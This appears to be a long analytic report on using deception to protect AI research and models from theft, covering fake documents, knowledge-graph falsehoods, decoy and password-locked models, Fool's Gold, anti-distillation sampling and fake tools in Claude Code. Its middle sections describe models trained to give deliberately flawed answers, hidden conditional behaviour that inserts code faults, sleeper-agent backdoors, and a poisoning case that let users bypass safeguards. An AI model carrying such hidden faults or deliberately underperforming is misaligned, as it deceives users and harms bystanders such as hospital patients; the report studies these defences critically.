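importance = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents that contain the word)

A word scores highly if it is common in this document and rare elsewhere. The program ranks the nouns by this score and divides them into 20 equal bins. In the tests, it replaced words only in the six bins just below the top one. Changing the minor words in the lowest 13 bins would do little harm, and readers would be more likely to notice a change to the most important words, in the top bin.

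To make each fake believable but wrong, the program chooses replacements close in meaning to the original words, while requiring a minimum number of changes and a minimum total distance from the real text. It also favours fakes that differ from one another. Abdibayev and colleagues built one version that calculates the best replacement for each word and another that draws replacements at random from the cluster. The random version fooled more readers, and the researchers suggest that its choices are harder to reverse. After about 50 hours of preparation for a field, it could produce 50 fakes of a patent in 12 seconds or less.

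Whoever wrote the real document can reject a suggested replacement and write a better one. Dongkai Chen, one of the developers, says in Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) that this combination of human and machine ingenuity could cost thieves even more.

#### How well the fakes fooled readers

The researchers took ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents and made 12 fakes of each. For each patent, readers saw all 13 versions and ranked the three they thought most likely to be real. Ten online crowd workers judged the patents in each subject, with bonuses for the best scores, and ten computer science graduate students also judged the computer science patents.

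| Readers | Subject | First choice correct | Real patent among three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Chemistry | 12% | 34% |
| Crowd workers | Computer science | 23% | 44% |
| Graduate students | Computer science | 31% | 52% |
| Random guessing | Either | 8% | 23% |

Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers* reported that chemistry graduate students also took part, but Abdibayev and colleagues describe only crowd workers for chemistry.

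The graduate students chose a fake first 69 per cent of the time, so the program clearly made the real patent harder to find. But they still chose the real one first four times as often as they would have by chance, after spending only about 20 minutes on each set of 13. A rival's specialists would have weeks, other stolen files for comparison, and computers to test the methods on.

The readers also knew they were looking for one real patent among fakes, so the experiment measured how well WE-FORGE confuses a suspicious thief, not how often an unsuspecting one would believe a single false document. No one followed the false instructions to see whether they failed. WE-FORGE relies on a large enough change in wording to make a document wrong, but a method with a different solvent may work just as well. It also leaves the most important words unchanged, which may give away the main idea.

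AI research would be harder to fake than these patents. WE-FORGE changes the text but not the figures, flowcharts or tables, so a thief might find a chart that contradicts the paragraph beside it. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022), which describes a later system built on a pretrained language model, criticises WE-FORGE for replacing only nouns and ignoring their context. In a training recipe, the important detail may be a number or the order of two steps. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) argues that key information is seldom confined to a few words, and recommends changes throughout a document while keeping about 70 per cent of its words. Research plans would be a particular problem. V. S. Subrahmanian, who led the work on WE-FORGE, told Scientific American that a document recommending a course of action would be much more complex to fake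 than a technical formula.

### AURA and the secret key

AURA, a newer system, adds falsehoods to a database and gives authorised users a key that removes them. Wang, Lv and colleagues designed it for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things (*Making Theft Useless*, 2026). A drug company's graph might link a compound to the gene it affects and the gene to a disease. A language model looks up the relevant links and uses them to answer people's questions.

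AURA first finds a small set of entries that together touch every link in the graph. It generates plausible falsehoods for each entry. Some are false links between real entries, and others are invented entries with the same links as a real one. AURA tests the candidates on sample questions and keeps whichever changes the answers most. Every item in the graph, true or false, carries an encrypted tag. The owner's system decrypts the tags and removes the false items before the language model sees them, but a thief without the key can't read the tags.

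Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four sets of questions with four language models. A thief's system using the stolen graph got right only about 5 per cent of the questions that the original system had answered correctly. When they tried to clean one of the graphs with a program that deletes implausible links, it removed 19.8 per cent of the falsehoods, and the thief's accuracy rose to 17.7 per cent. They had trained the program on the original graph, which a real thief wouldn't have. Authorised users got exactly the same answers as before but waited about 1 to 14 per cent longer for them.

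These results are strong against a thief who plugs the stolen graph into a language model and accepts its answers. But some of the answers counted as wrong were "don't know" responses or included both the true and the false fact, which would warn an attentive thief. Wang and colleagues also assume that the thief won't have experts check the graph, because anyone with such a team could probably build their own graph. A rival AI developer already has experts. It steals research to save time and computing power, and checking a result can take far less of both than discovering it.

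A research archive is harder to protect this way because people read it directly. Every question to AURA's graph passes through software that can remove falsehoods, but researchers download papers, print them, paste paragraphs into messages and remember what they have read. A false experiment also has to agree with the code, charts and discussions around it, while a false entry in a graph may be a single link.

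Another problem arises if the intruder uses an employee's account, as in the invented case at the start, where the intruder reads documents as the research engineer. If the archive removed falsehoods for authorised accounts, the intruder would see the clean version too. The developer could withhold the key from that account once it knew about the theft, but a second stolen account that nobody had found would still show the truth, and the intruder could compare the two versions. AURA has a similar weakness, since a dishonest employee can question the owner's system and collect clean answers. Wang and colleagues expect monitoring to catch this because copying much of the graph would take a great many questions, but copying a few hundred research papers would take far fewer.

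### The cost of checking 20 stolen recipes

In an invented example of what false research might cost a rival, the rival steals 20 training recipes, four of them false. Testing each recipe costs 1 unit. The tests catch 80 per cent of the false recipes and pass every true one. Each false recipe that passes leads to a failed training run costing 100 units. A test would cost 1 per cent as much as a full run if it used a model a tenth of the full size.

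The rival spends 20 units on tests. On average, 0.8 of the four false recipes get through, which costs another 80 units. The total expected cost is

20 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 × 100 = 100 units.

The rival also has 16 true recipes, so it still gains from the theft if each is worth more than 100 ÷ 16, or 6.25 units. A recipe that saves 10 per cent of the computing on a 100-unit run is worth 10 units the first time the rival uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a rival can apply a good training method to several generations of models, so even a 4 per cent saving would exceed 6.25 units by the second run.

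A thief who steals a true recipe also avoids repeating the failed experiments that led to it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing, not counting earlier research and trial experiments.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| False recipes caught | Expected cost to the rival | Value each true recipe must exceed |
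|---|---|---|
| None, because the rival runs no tests | 400 | 25 |
| 50% | 220 | 13.75 |
| 80% | 100 | 6.25 |
| 95% | 40 | 2.50 |
| 99% | 24 | 1.50 |

Claims about what happens only in the largest models would push the rival towards the top of the table, because small tests would miss most of the false ones. Repeating a small test wouldn't help, since it would miss the same lie every time. A larger test might not be worth running. If a 10-unit test caught 95 per cent of the false recipes, using it on all 20 recipes would take 200 units before any failed run, twice the total for the small test, so a sensible rival would accept some risk of a failed run instead.

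The example probably exaggerates the cost of one failure. Engineers watch a model's progress during training and can stop a run that is going badly. If they stopped each failed run a quarter of the way through, the rival's total cost would fall from 100 units to 40. But a developer often combines several new methods in one run. If the rival put every recipe that passed its tests into a single run, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent. If that happened, its engineers would have to work out which recipe had caused the trouble.

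More fakes would reduce the rival's gain from the theft. Suppose the rival steals 13 versions of one recipe, 12 of them false, as in the WE-FORGE experiment. Testing them all takes 13 units, and on average 2.4 false versions pass along with the true one. If the rival then tries the versions that passed at full scale in random order, it can expect 1.2 failures before it reaches the true recipe. Finding the true recipe would therefore take 133 units. But a thief who sees 13 conflicting versions of one document will know that someone is lying, and can compare them. If each fake changes a different selection of words, as WE-FORGE's design encourages, the wording that most versions share is probably the original.

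Suspicion can also harm the rival. *Rouxii* notes that in the Tularosa Study a warning alone hindered attackers, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. If the rival in the example threw away four true recipes out of caution, the other 12 would each have to be worth more than 8.33 units. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the study's two days of network attacks are only a rough guide to how a laboratory would treat doubtful research.

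Checking also takes time, and research loses value as others catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If a rival spent four months checking a recipe, progress elsewhere at that pace would cut the computing needed by about 29 per cent.

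### Other ways to catch the lie

A rival may be able to check a recipe without running it. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently rated human sources as the most serious threat to AI research secrets, partly because employees can reveal them in casual conversations or conference talks. A rival needs much less information from a source to check a claim than to steal a method. A former employee might only have to say whether the company really changed its data mixture last spring. Unlike MI5 with its double agents, a company can't control everyone who might contradict the lie. If few employees know each secret, though, finding one who has never heard of a method is weaker evidence that the method is false.

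A rival can also check stolen research against the developer's products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's design from its test results, outputs and response speed. If a stolen paper describes a design that should make the model slow, but customers get answers almost at once, the rival has reason to doubt the paper. Stolen model weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The developer could most safely lie about training techniques that leave no visible trace in the finished model.

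Published research limits what a deceiver can claim. A false result that contradicts several independent papers would attract attention, so the deceiver has to choose a question that outsiders haven't answered. Even then, a university group might publish the answer a month later.

An AI agent could make this checking cheaper by turning a write-up into working code and running the experiment, which would save the rival's engineers time but wouldn't reduce the computing needed. In the example, halving the cost of every test would save the rival only 10 units. More varied tests would help more, since raising the catch rate from 80 to 95 per cent would save 60. Testing a claim about large models would still require a large run. An agent might also fail to reproduce a true result because the write-up left out something that everyone at the developer knew, and a rival that treated every such failure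 as a sign of deception would discard good research.

### Protecting the developer's own research

False research can mislead the developer's own staff, who have more reason than the rival to trust it because they know the supposed author and don't expect colleagues to plant lies. In the example, a single failed run that lost the developer 100 units would cancel out the rival's entire expected loss from the four false recipes.

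The simplest precaution is to show the false files only to the stolen account, in a copy of the archive that nobody else uses. The engineer who owns the account would need a new one, and someone would have to keep the old one looking active. If the intruder had other accounts, false files in the real archive would be more convincing, but colleagues could also find them.

WE-FORGE puts an authentication code in every version of a document, and an authorised user can identify the real version with a private key. This works while people open whole files with the right software. When a researcher copies a paragraph into a chat or repeats a number in a meeting, the code stays in the file, so colleagues can't use it to check whether the material is real. The key also has to stay off any machine the intruder controls.

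Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stronger method called file tainting. The operating system tags a sensitive file, carries the tag over to copies and extracts, and blocks them from unauthorised destinations. They recommend it for protecting genuine research, but a developer could tag false research in the same way. They also suggest making copies expire automatically. Without an expiry date, a false report that a method failed might outlast the operation and discourage a new employee from trying the method years later.

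The developer's AI tools need separate protection because they can search far more files than a person would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access may show employees restricted material. An assistant could likewise include a false recipe in a summary without citing the source. If the developer trained a new model on its internal documents, deleting the false file later wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it.

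*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes hidden marks meant to expose unauthorised uploads of documents to AI services. One technique replaces letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as Cyrillic, and another has a language model choose words that carry a hidden message. A developer could also put such marks in its false research and program its own tools to reject any document that carried one. An intruder who obtained the detector could use it to sort the true files from the false, so the developer would have to guard it as closely as a list of the false files.

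The developer also has to decide whom to tell about the false files. Warning every researcher who might come across them would protect their work, but any of them could reveal the secret. If only a few people know, someone else may spend weeks on a false result and then ask its supposed author for help. The developer could reduce this risk by not falsifying safety research and lying only about subjects that none of its staff are studying. But the archive would contain few genuine documents on those subjects, and an intruder who had spent eleven weeks in it might wonder why a new subject had appeared.

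## Could model weights or outputs be doctored against a thief?

A thief can check stolen model weights by running the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to test a stolen training recipe with a training run. Anyone with enough chips to use the weights can soon find out how good the model is.

Most developers sell access to their best models, so a thief can put the same questions to the stolen copy and the public service and compare the answers. Some differences would not be evidence of doctoring, because developers put filters around the models they sell. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation, but Fable 5 has filters that block more requests. Someone who stole those weights would get answers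 that the public service refuses to give. On ordinary programming and maths problems, though, the copy and the service should perform almost equally well.

In the invented case, the developer could leave the intruder a decoy in place of its newest model. The table lists four possible decoys and what a thief could learn about each.

| Decoy | Benchmarks | Further training | Comparison with the public service |
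|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model passed off as the best | Low scores | Gains no larger than for other models of its size | Clearly worse than what customers get |
| Locked model | Low scores | Missing abilities return suspiciously fast | A large gap, which suggests a lock |
| Model with hidden conditional behaviour | Normal scores unless a question meets the condition | May leave the behaviour in place, weaken it or set it off | Matching answers until something meets the condition |
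| Marked model | Normal scores | May wear the mark away | Matching answers to everything except a few secret prompts |

### Weaker models and locked models

The simplest decoy is an older or smaller model stored under the newest one's name. It takes little work to prepare, but low benchmark scores would soon expose it. The developer could explain the poor scores by labelling it an unfinished checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, but the thief would then probably keep looking for the finished version. The developer also gives away a working model. It loses nothing if it has already published that model's weights, but the thief can then recognise the decoy by comparing it with the published version.

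A locked model has its full abilities but uses them only when a request contains a secret password. The developer's servers add the password to every customer's request. A thief who runs a copy of the model without the password gets the answers of a much weaker model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built these "password-locked models" in 2024 to study how well testers can bring out hidden abilities. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study that reviews this work, notes that a few correct examples were enough to unlock them.

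A rival laboratory has plenty of correct examples, since it trains its own models on solved problems. The password is another weak point, because the developer's serving software has to contain it and an intruder already in the network might find it there. Similarly, a second stolen account could expose the true files in an archive protected like AURA's database. A thief who steals a locked decoy could therefore end up with the model the developer wanted to protect.

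### Hidden behaviour and marks

A model with hidden conditional behaviour works normally until a particular condition is met. It might write correct code for most requests but insert a subtle fault whenever a request mentions a certain type of chip. Such a decoy could pass inspection and fail later, as Weiss wanted the altered goods meant for the Soviets to do.

Further training might not remove the fault. Russinovich cites a 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents*, in which hidden behaviour survived safety training. But he also cites later work in which researchers detected such behaviour by reading a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A thief who holds the weights can examine this activity, which an ordinary customer of the public service never sees. Other researchers have sometimes reconstructed the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour.

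A developer might mark a model by training it to give an odd but harmless reply to a few secret prompts. The mark does the thief no harm, but it could help the developer recognize a stolen copy. If a rival later released a suspiciously similar product, the developer could send it those prompts and look for the reply. By marking the copy in each storage system differently, the developer could also learn which system the thief had reached, as with a canary trap. But the developer could not test a laboratory that used stolen weights only for its own research, because it would have no way to send the prompts to that laboratory's model.

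### Theft leaves the weights unchanged

Anyone who wants a model to fail only for a thief has to find a condition that applies to nobody else. Theft alone does not provide one, because a perfect copy has the same weights as the original. Given the same request and settings, it performs the same calculation on the thief's computers as on the developer's. Russinovich also points out that weights send nothing back to the developer once they leave its control.

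The hidden behaviour must therefore depend on something the thief does after the theft, such as leaving out a password, asking about subjects that honest users avoid, or altering the weights. None of these is a reliable sign of theft. One of the developer's own researchers might forget the password, and a careful thief might use instructions stolen from the same network to run the copy exactly as the developer does, and so get a model that works properly.

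### Fool's Gold

Russinovich's Fool's Gold method, published in August 2026, makes a model give wrong answers if someone removes its safety behaviour. He designed it for open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models usually refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can edit them to stop the refusals. Edited versions of almost every popular model appear online within days. Fool's Gold is meant to make the edited model's answers untrustworthy, not to prevent the editing.

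During training, software simulates the removal of the model's safety behaviour. In that state, the model learns to answer dangerous requests fluently and confidently but with a crucial element wrong. In its normal state, it learns to keep refusing those requests and to answer ordinary questions as before, and both kinds of training change the same weights.

Russinovich then refined the result in rounds. In each round he removed the current version's refusals, collected its answers and had another AI model judge them. Further training made the flawed answers more likely and the usable ones less likely. When he tried this second stage without the first on one model, only about 5 per cent of the answers were flawed, barely more than without any defence.

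#### The marker experiment

Russinovich ran a controlled experiment to test whether the simulation ties behaviour to the altered state. He trained the model Qwen3-14B to reply to certain prompts with a marker, a fixed and harmless piece of text. In one version of the training, the marker was the right response only while the simulated removal was in effect. In the other, the model learned the marker in its normal state. The two versions were otherwise the same, and he repeated each three times with different random starting points.

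On 101 new prompts per run, the model trained with the simulation produced the marker in 0.55 per cent of its replies before it stopped refusing requests and 99.98 per cent afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

This result is the study's clearest evidence that a developer can train a model to behave differently after someone alters its weights in a predictable way. It also suggests that a developer could mark a model's weights so that the mark appears only in altered copies. But a marker is much simpler than a convincing wrong answer, and the experiment used one model and one type of alteration.

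#### Eight models

Russinovich tested the full method on eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards that were not used in their training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 counted an answer as flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table shows the share of answers that were flawed, excluding refusals.

| Model | Flawed with Fool's Gold | Flawed without it |
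|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 14% |

Seven models passed the tests Russinovich set in advance, which included a minimum of 40 per cent flawed answers. Qwen3.5-9B failed. The seven gave flawed answers 51 to 90 per cent of the time, an increase of 27 to 84 percentage points over the same models without the defence. The increase is a better measure than the total, because gpt-oss-20b gave flawed answers nearly half the time even without the defence.

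The size of the effect is uncertain because an AI model, GPT-4.1, did most of the judging. A human specialist rechecked 154 of its verdicts and confirmed about 86 per cent of the "flawed" ones, but also found serious errors in many answers it had passed. Some of those answers came from undefended models, so correcting for the missed errors roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defence, though it remained positive for the models checked.

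#### Recovering the truth

An attacker can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Russinovich tested this by collecting 64 answers to each question and combining the most common version of each important detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for two of 24 prompts (8.3 per cent) on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5 per cent) on Qwen3.5-27B, where the defence largely failed against a patient attacker.

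The method works best when the true details recur and the false ones vary, because the vote then selects the true ones. Qwen3-14B tended to repeat the same false details, so the vote often selected those instead. When Russinovich simulated an attacker who could check every suggested detail, the success rate on Qwen3-14B rose to about 42 per cent. Checking could not raise it further because some correct details never came up; of 100 that he examined, 20 were missing from all 64 answers.

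Outside information helped the attacker more. Further training on unchecked answers from a different model cut the share of flawed answers from Qwen3-14B from 83 to 30 per cent. A rival AI developer has its own models and could buy access to others, so it is much better placed than the isolated attacker Russinovich designed the defence against.

#### Why it would do little against a spy

Fool's Gold fails completely if the thief can get a clean copy of the model. Russinovich therefore proposes the method only for a model's first release, while the developer still holds every clean copy. But a spy inside the developer's network needs only one copy saved before the defensive training, and the network may contain earlier checkpoints, backups and copies on many servers.

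The experiments also used altered open models rather than stolen ones. A foreign laboratory that steals a leading model probably wants its skill at programming, mathematics and research. Fool's Gold is designed to preserve these abilities, and scores on a standard maths benchmark fell by no more than two percentage points on any model. The false answers are triggered only if the thief removes the model's refusals. Someone who gets past the refusals with a cleverly worded request, without changing the weights, also avoids the false answers. In a test of this on Qwen3-14B, 19 per cent of answers were flawed, about the same as for the original model.

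A thief with technical staff could also examine the model's internal activity. On Qwen3-14B, a program that did this could tell flawed answers from sound ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The program needed answers already labelled as right or wrong, and strict filtering discarded seven in eight answers. The program could not supply missing facts, but a rival would learn from it that something was wrong with the model.

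A developer might try to make a model that programs or does research badly after some other alteration, such as further training by a rival that stole it. The developer would have to predict that training well enough to simulate it, and there are many more ways to continue a model's training than to strip out its refusals. Russinovich cites two related methods that researchers have tested, self-destructing models (2023) and SOPHON (2024). Both simulate further training in advance so that a model performs badly when someone adapts it to a task its developer wants to prevent. He also cites research in which attackers overcame such defences by adjusting how they trained the model. Microsoft has not released any model with the Fool's Gold defence, partly because of the accidents it could cause.

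### Copying through the public service

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. It can buy access, ask many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many could have passed for busy customers.

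Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence, and TechInformed reported that none of the three accused developers had responded publicly. Other American companies have described similar behaviour. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On 8 September, three US agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, including the three Anthropic had accused, according to MeriTalk. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' evidence.

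Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic an unusual chance to watch the copying in progress. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic listed its responses as better detection, sharing information with other companies, stricter account checks and new safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation. It did not say that it had fed MiniMax false answers.

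Deceiving a copier has some advantages over deceiving a spy in the network. The developer controls every answer the copier collects, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a false archive. If the copier later releases a model, the developer can test it for signs of the false material, a check the CIA never had on Merlin. But honest customers use the same service, so any change to the answers may reach them too.

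### False answers for suspicious customers

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. Suppose a company sells a program that identifies dog breeds. Someone who wants to copy it but doesn't have enough dog pictures can send it thousands of cat pictures and train a new program on the replies. This works because even a cat labelled "80 per cent terrier" reveals something about how the original distinguishes breeds.

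Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed giving deliberately wrong answers to such pictures. Their system measured how confident the classifier was about each picture. When confidence was low, as it usually is for pictures unlike those in the training data, the system sent an answer from a second model trained to be wrong. This lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40 per cent, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than half a percentage point.

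Newer copying methods largely overcame that defence. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it against attackers who generated more suitable pictures. On one common image dataset, the best copy reached 94 per cent accuracy with no defence and 88 per cent against the 2019 method. The paper's own system kept it to 15 per cent.

Model-Guardian's false answers are milder. It adds the same amount to the probability of every category and rescales the results. If the original answer is 90 per cent poodle, 8 per cent spaniel and 2 per cent beagle, adding 1 to each probability and rescaling gives 47.5, 27 and 25.5 per cent. "Poodle" still comes first, so a customer whom the system wrongly suspects gets the right breed, but the copier loses much of the detail. Model-Guardian also cuts off any user who has sent 50,000 pictures if it considers more than half of them suspicious. The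 attackers were allowed at least 10 million pictures, so the cut-off probably explains part of its success.

Copiers of language models are harder to pick out, because their individual requests can look ordinary. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers might write something similar, and the prompt became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. By the time a developer notices such a pattern, the copier may already have many true answers.

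### Antidistillation sampling

A developer that can't tell copiers from customers could alter everyone's answers slightly, in a way that harms a model trained on them more than it harms a reader. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before a final answer. These traces are especially valuable to a copier because they contain the method as well as the result.

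A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Savani and colleagues add a bonus for tokens that would make a copier's model worse:

chance of choosing token *x* is proportional to exp(log *p*(*x*) / *τ* + *λ* × *Δ*(*x*)).

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's normal probability for the token, and *τ* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. *Δ*(*x*) estimates how much training on the token would damage a copier's model. The developer sets *λ*, which controls how strongly that estimate affects the choice.

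Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and *τ* is 1. If *λ* × *Δ* is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, their probabilities become 36 and 64 per cent. The second token was already reasonable, so the sentence may still make sense, but the software now picks that token more often than the original model would have.

The developer doesn't know what model the copier is training, so it uses a small stand-in. It calculates once which change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a chosen task, such as solving maths problems, and makes a second version with a small change in that direction. It then compares the two versions:

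*Δ*(*x*) ≈ (log probability of *x* in the worse version − log probability of *x* in the original) / size of the change.

If the worse version gives a token a higher probability, learning that token would tend to push a model in the same harmful direction. The comparison requires two runs of the stand-in for every token the main model writes, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

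Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition maths problems, using a copier's model from a different family than the stand-in. They could make the copier's model less accurate than it was before distillation while the original still got 70 per cent of the problems right. Doing the same damage by making the original's choices more random lowered its accuracy to 20 per cent. Even with the better method, customers received worse answers than the unprotected model would have given. Libon and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a stronger setting makes both models worse but harms the copier's faster.

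Customers lose more than accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that the reasoning must also stay fluent and usable, because people read it. Other researchers have tried to alter less of the text or alter it more cleverly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces cut the score of a copier's model to about 10 per cent on a general-knowledge test, close to random guessing. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, so the copier is less likely to notice.

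### What the copier can repair

These tests mostly measure the copier's model right after distillation, but a real laboratory would normally keep training it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

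Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the original model's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. A 10 per cent reduction would take a model from 70 correct answers in 100 to 63, and they think even this would probably be too much for a commercial product. At all three strengths, the copier's model was worse after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean answers. They also did better than a model that had skipped distillation, so the doctored answers had helped the copier. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and at that setting the original model gave very bad answers to everyone.

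The copier in this experiment could repair the damage because maths problems have answers that a computer can check. Russinovich's work suggests that errors may persist or spread when nobody checks. He used reinforcement learning to train a model that had the Fool's Gold defence, rewarding answers that looked helpful whether or not they were correct. Afterwards, 53 to 65 per cent of its answers were still flawed. In another experiment, he trained a model without the defence on 80 plausible but false answers, and its share of flawed answers rose from 20 to 84 per cent.

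The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that false outputs do the most harm in subjects where the copier can't easily test an answer. False outputs may therefore do less to protect a model's programming ability, since a copier can test programs by running them. Javaheri and colleagues used small models and only maths problems, so the effect on leading models is uncertain.

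The main defence developers have deployed is withholding information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that a copier could still learn a great deal from the summaries. After reinforcement learning, a model trained with the help of the summaries did about as well as one trained on the full traces.

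Refusing to answer seems to work better where it is practical. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests had foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. A developer can refuse a narrow class of requests without losing most of its customers, but it can't refuse to write programs. Javaheri and colleagues think a better general defence would look for patterns across many related requests and act on them immediately.

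### The fake tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, five weeks after accusing the three Chinese developers, Anthropic accidentally revealed a deception of its own. An update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, included a file from which anyone could recover the program's full source code. A user named Chaofan Shou noticed, and many others copied the code before Anthropic withdrew the update.

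The code contained a setting called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it was on, Claude Code signaled Anthropic's servers to add fake tools to the instructions Claude receives with each request. A tool is an action the model can have the program carry out, such as searching a folder or running a test, and each comes with a short description of what it does. Anyone who recorded the exchanges to train a rival model would also record descriptions of tools that didn't exist, and the rival model might learn to call them.

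The source code is good evidence that Anthropic built this feature and meant it to spoil a copier's data, but much weaker evidence that the company used it. Anthropic could switch the feature on or off remotely, and the code does not show how often it did so or for which customers. The fake descriptions came from the servers, whose software did not leak. There is no public evidence that a copier collected any of them or that a rival's model became worse as a result.

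The feature also applied only when someone used the official Claude Code program directly with Anthropic's service. The copiers that Anthropic had described in February spread their traffic across its programming interface and other companies' cloud platforms, so many of their requests would never have received a fake tool. Even in the official program, software on the user's computer requested the fake tools, and a determined copier could interfere with that request.

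A second feature in the code substituted summaries for some of the text Claude writes between actions. This would withhold information from anyone trying to copy the model, as the reasoning summaries do, without adding anything false. In the leaked version, it was active only for Anthropic employees.

The leak probably damaged the fake tools more than it would have damaged an ordinary security measure. A lock can still work after a thief has seen its design, but a copier who knows about the fake tools can search its recordings for tools the real program doesn't have and delete them. Anthropic could invent more convincing fakes, but copiers would now be looking for them. The disclosure may also have made more work for copiers, because anyone who had already trained a model on Claude Code's traffic had a new reason to recheck the data.

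## What harm could the deception do?

The fake tools in Claude Code could have spoiled the training data of someone copying the model, but were unlikely to hurt anyone else. A doctored model could do much more damage, because a rival that steals a model usually intends to use it, and many of the people affected would have had no part in the theft.

### Harm to bystanders

Suppose the invented developer leaves the intruder a model that writes sound code but in rare circumstances inserts a subtle fault. The rival steals the model, tests it and builds a programming product on it. A software company buys the product and uses it to maintain hospital systems, and the fault ends up in a program that calculates drug doses. Neither the company nor the patients had any part in the theft.

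Making the fault rarer makes testers less likely to find it, but a large body of users would still encounter it. If it appears in one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has less than a 10 per cent chance of triggering it, while a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about 100 faults daily. The developer could not easily fix the problem, because warning the hospitals would reveal the operation, and it probably wouldn't know which hospitals to warn.

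Stolen abilities can also reach armies. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 military AI contracts that found systematic pathways from China's commercial laboratories to its armed forces. A targeting system with a hidden fault may strike the wrong building rather than fail to strike, though some planners might welcome a fault in a rival's weapons.

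Publishing a sabotaged model would spread the fault further. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, which anyone can then copy, adapt or use to train other models. Just Security warns that a model distilled from an American one may lack the original's safety restrictions, and that releasing it openly could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical and biological weapons. A sabotaged model released the same way could end up in businesses in the country of the developer that sabotaged it.

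Some evidence suggests that planted material can travel this far. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories. According to the report, DeepSeek's R1 model learned from the text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. The researcher worked alone and had no control over who used R1 afterwards. A July 2026 RAND report describes AI incidents spreading through infrastructure and supply chains, but these are planning scenarios, not observed events.

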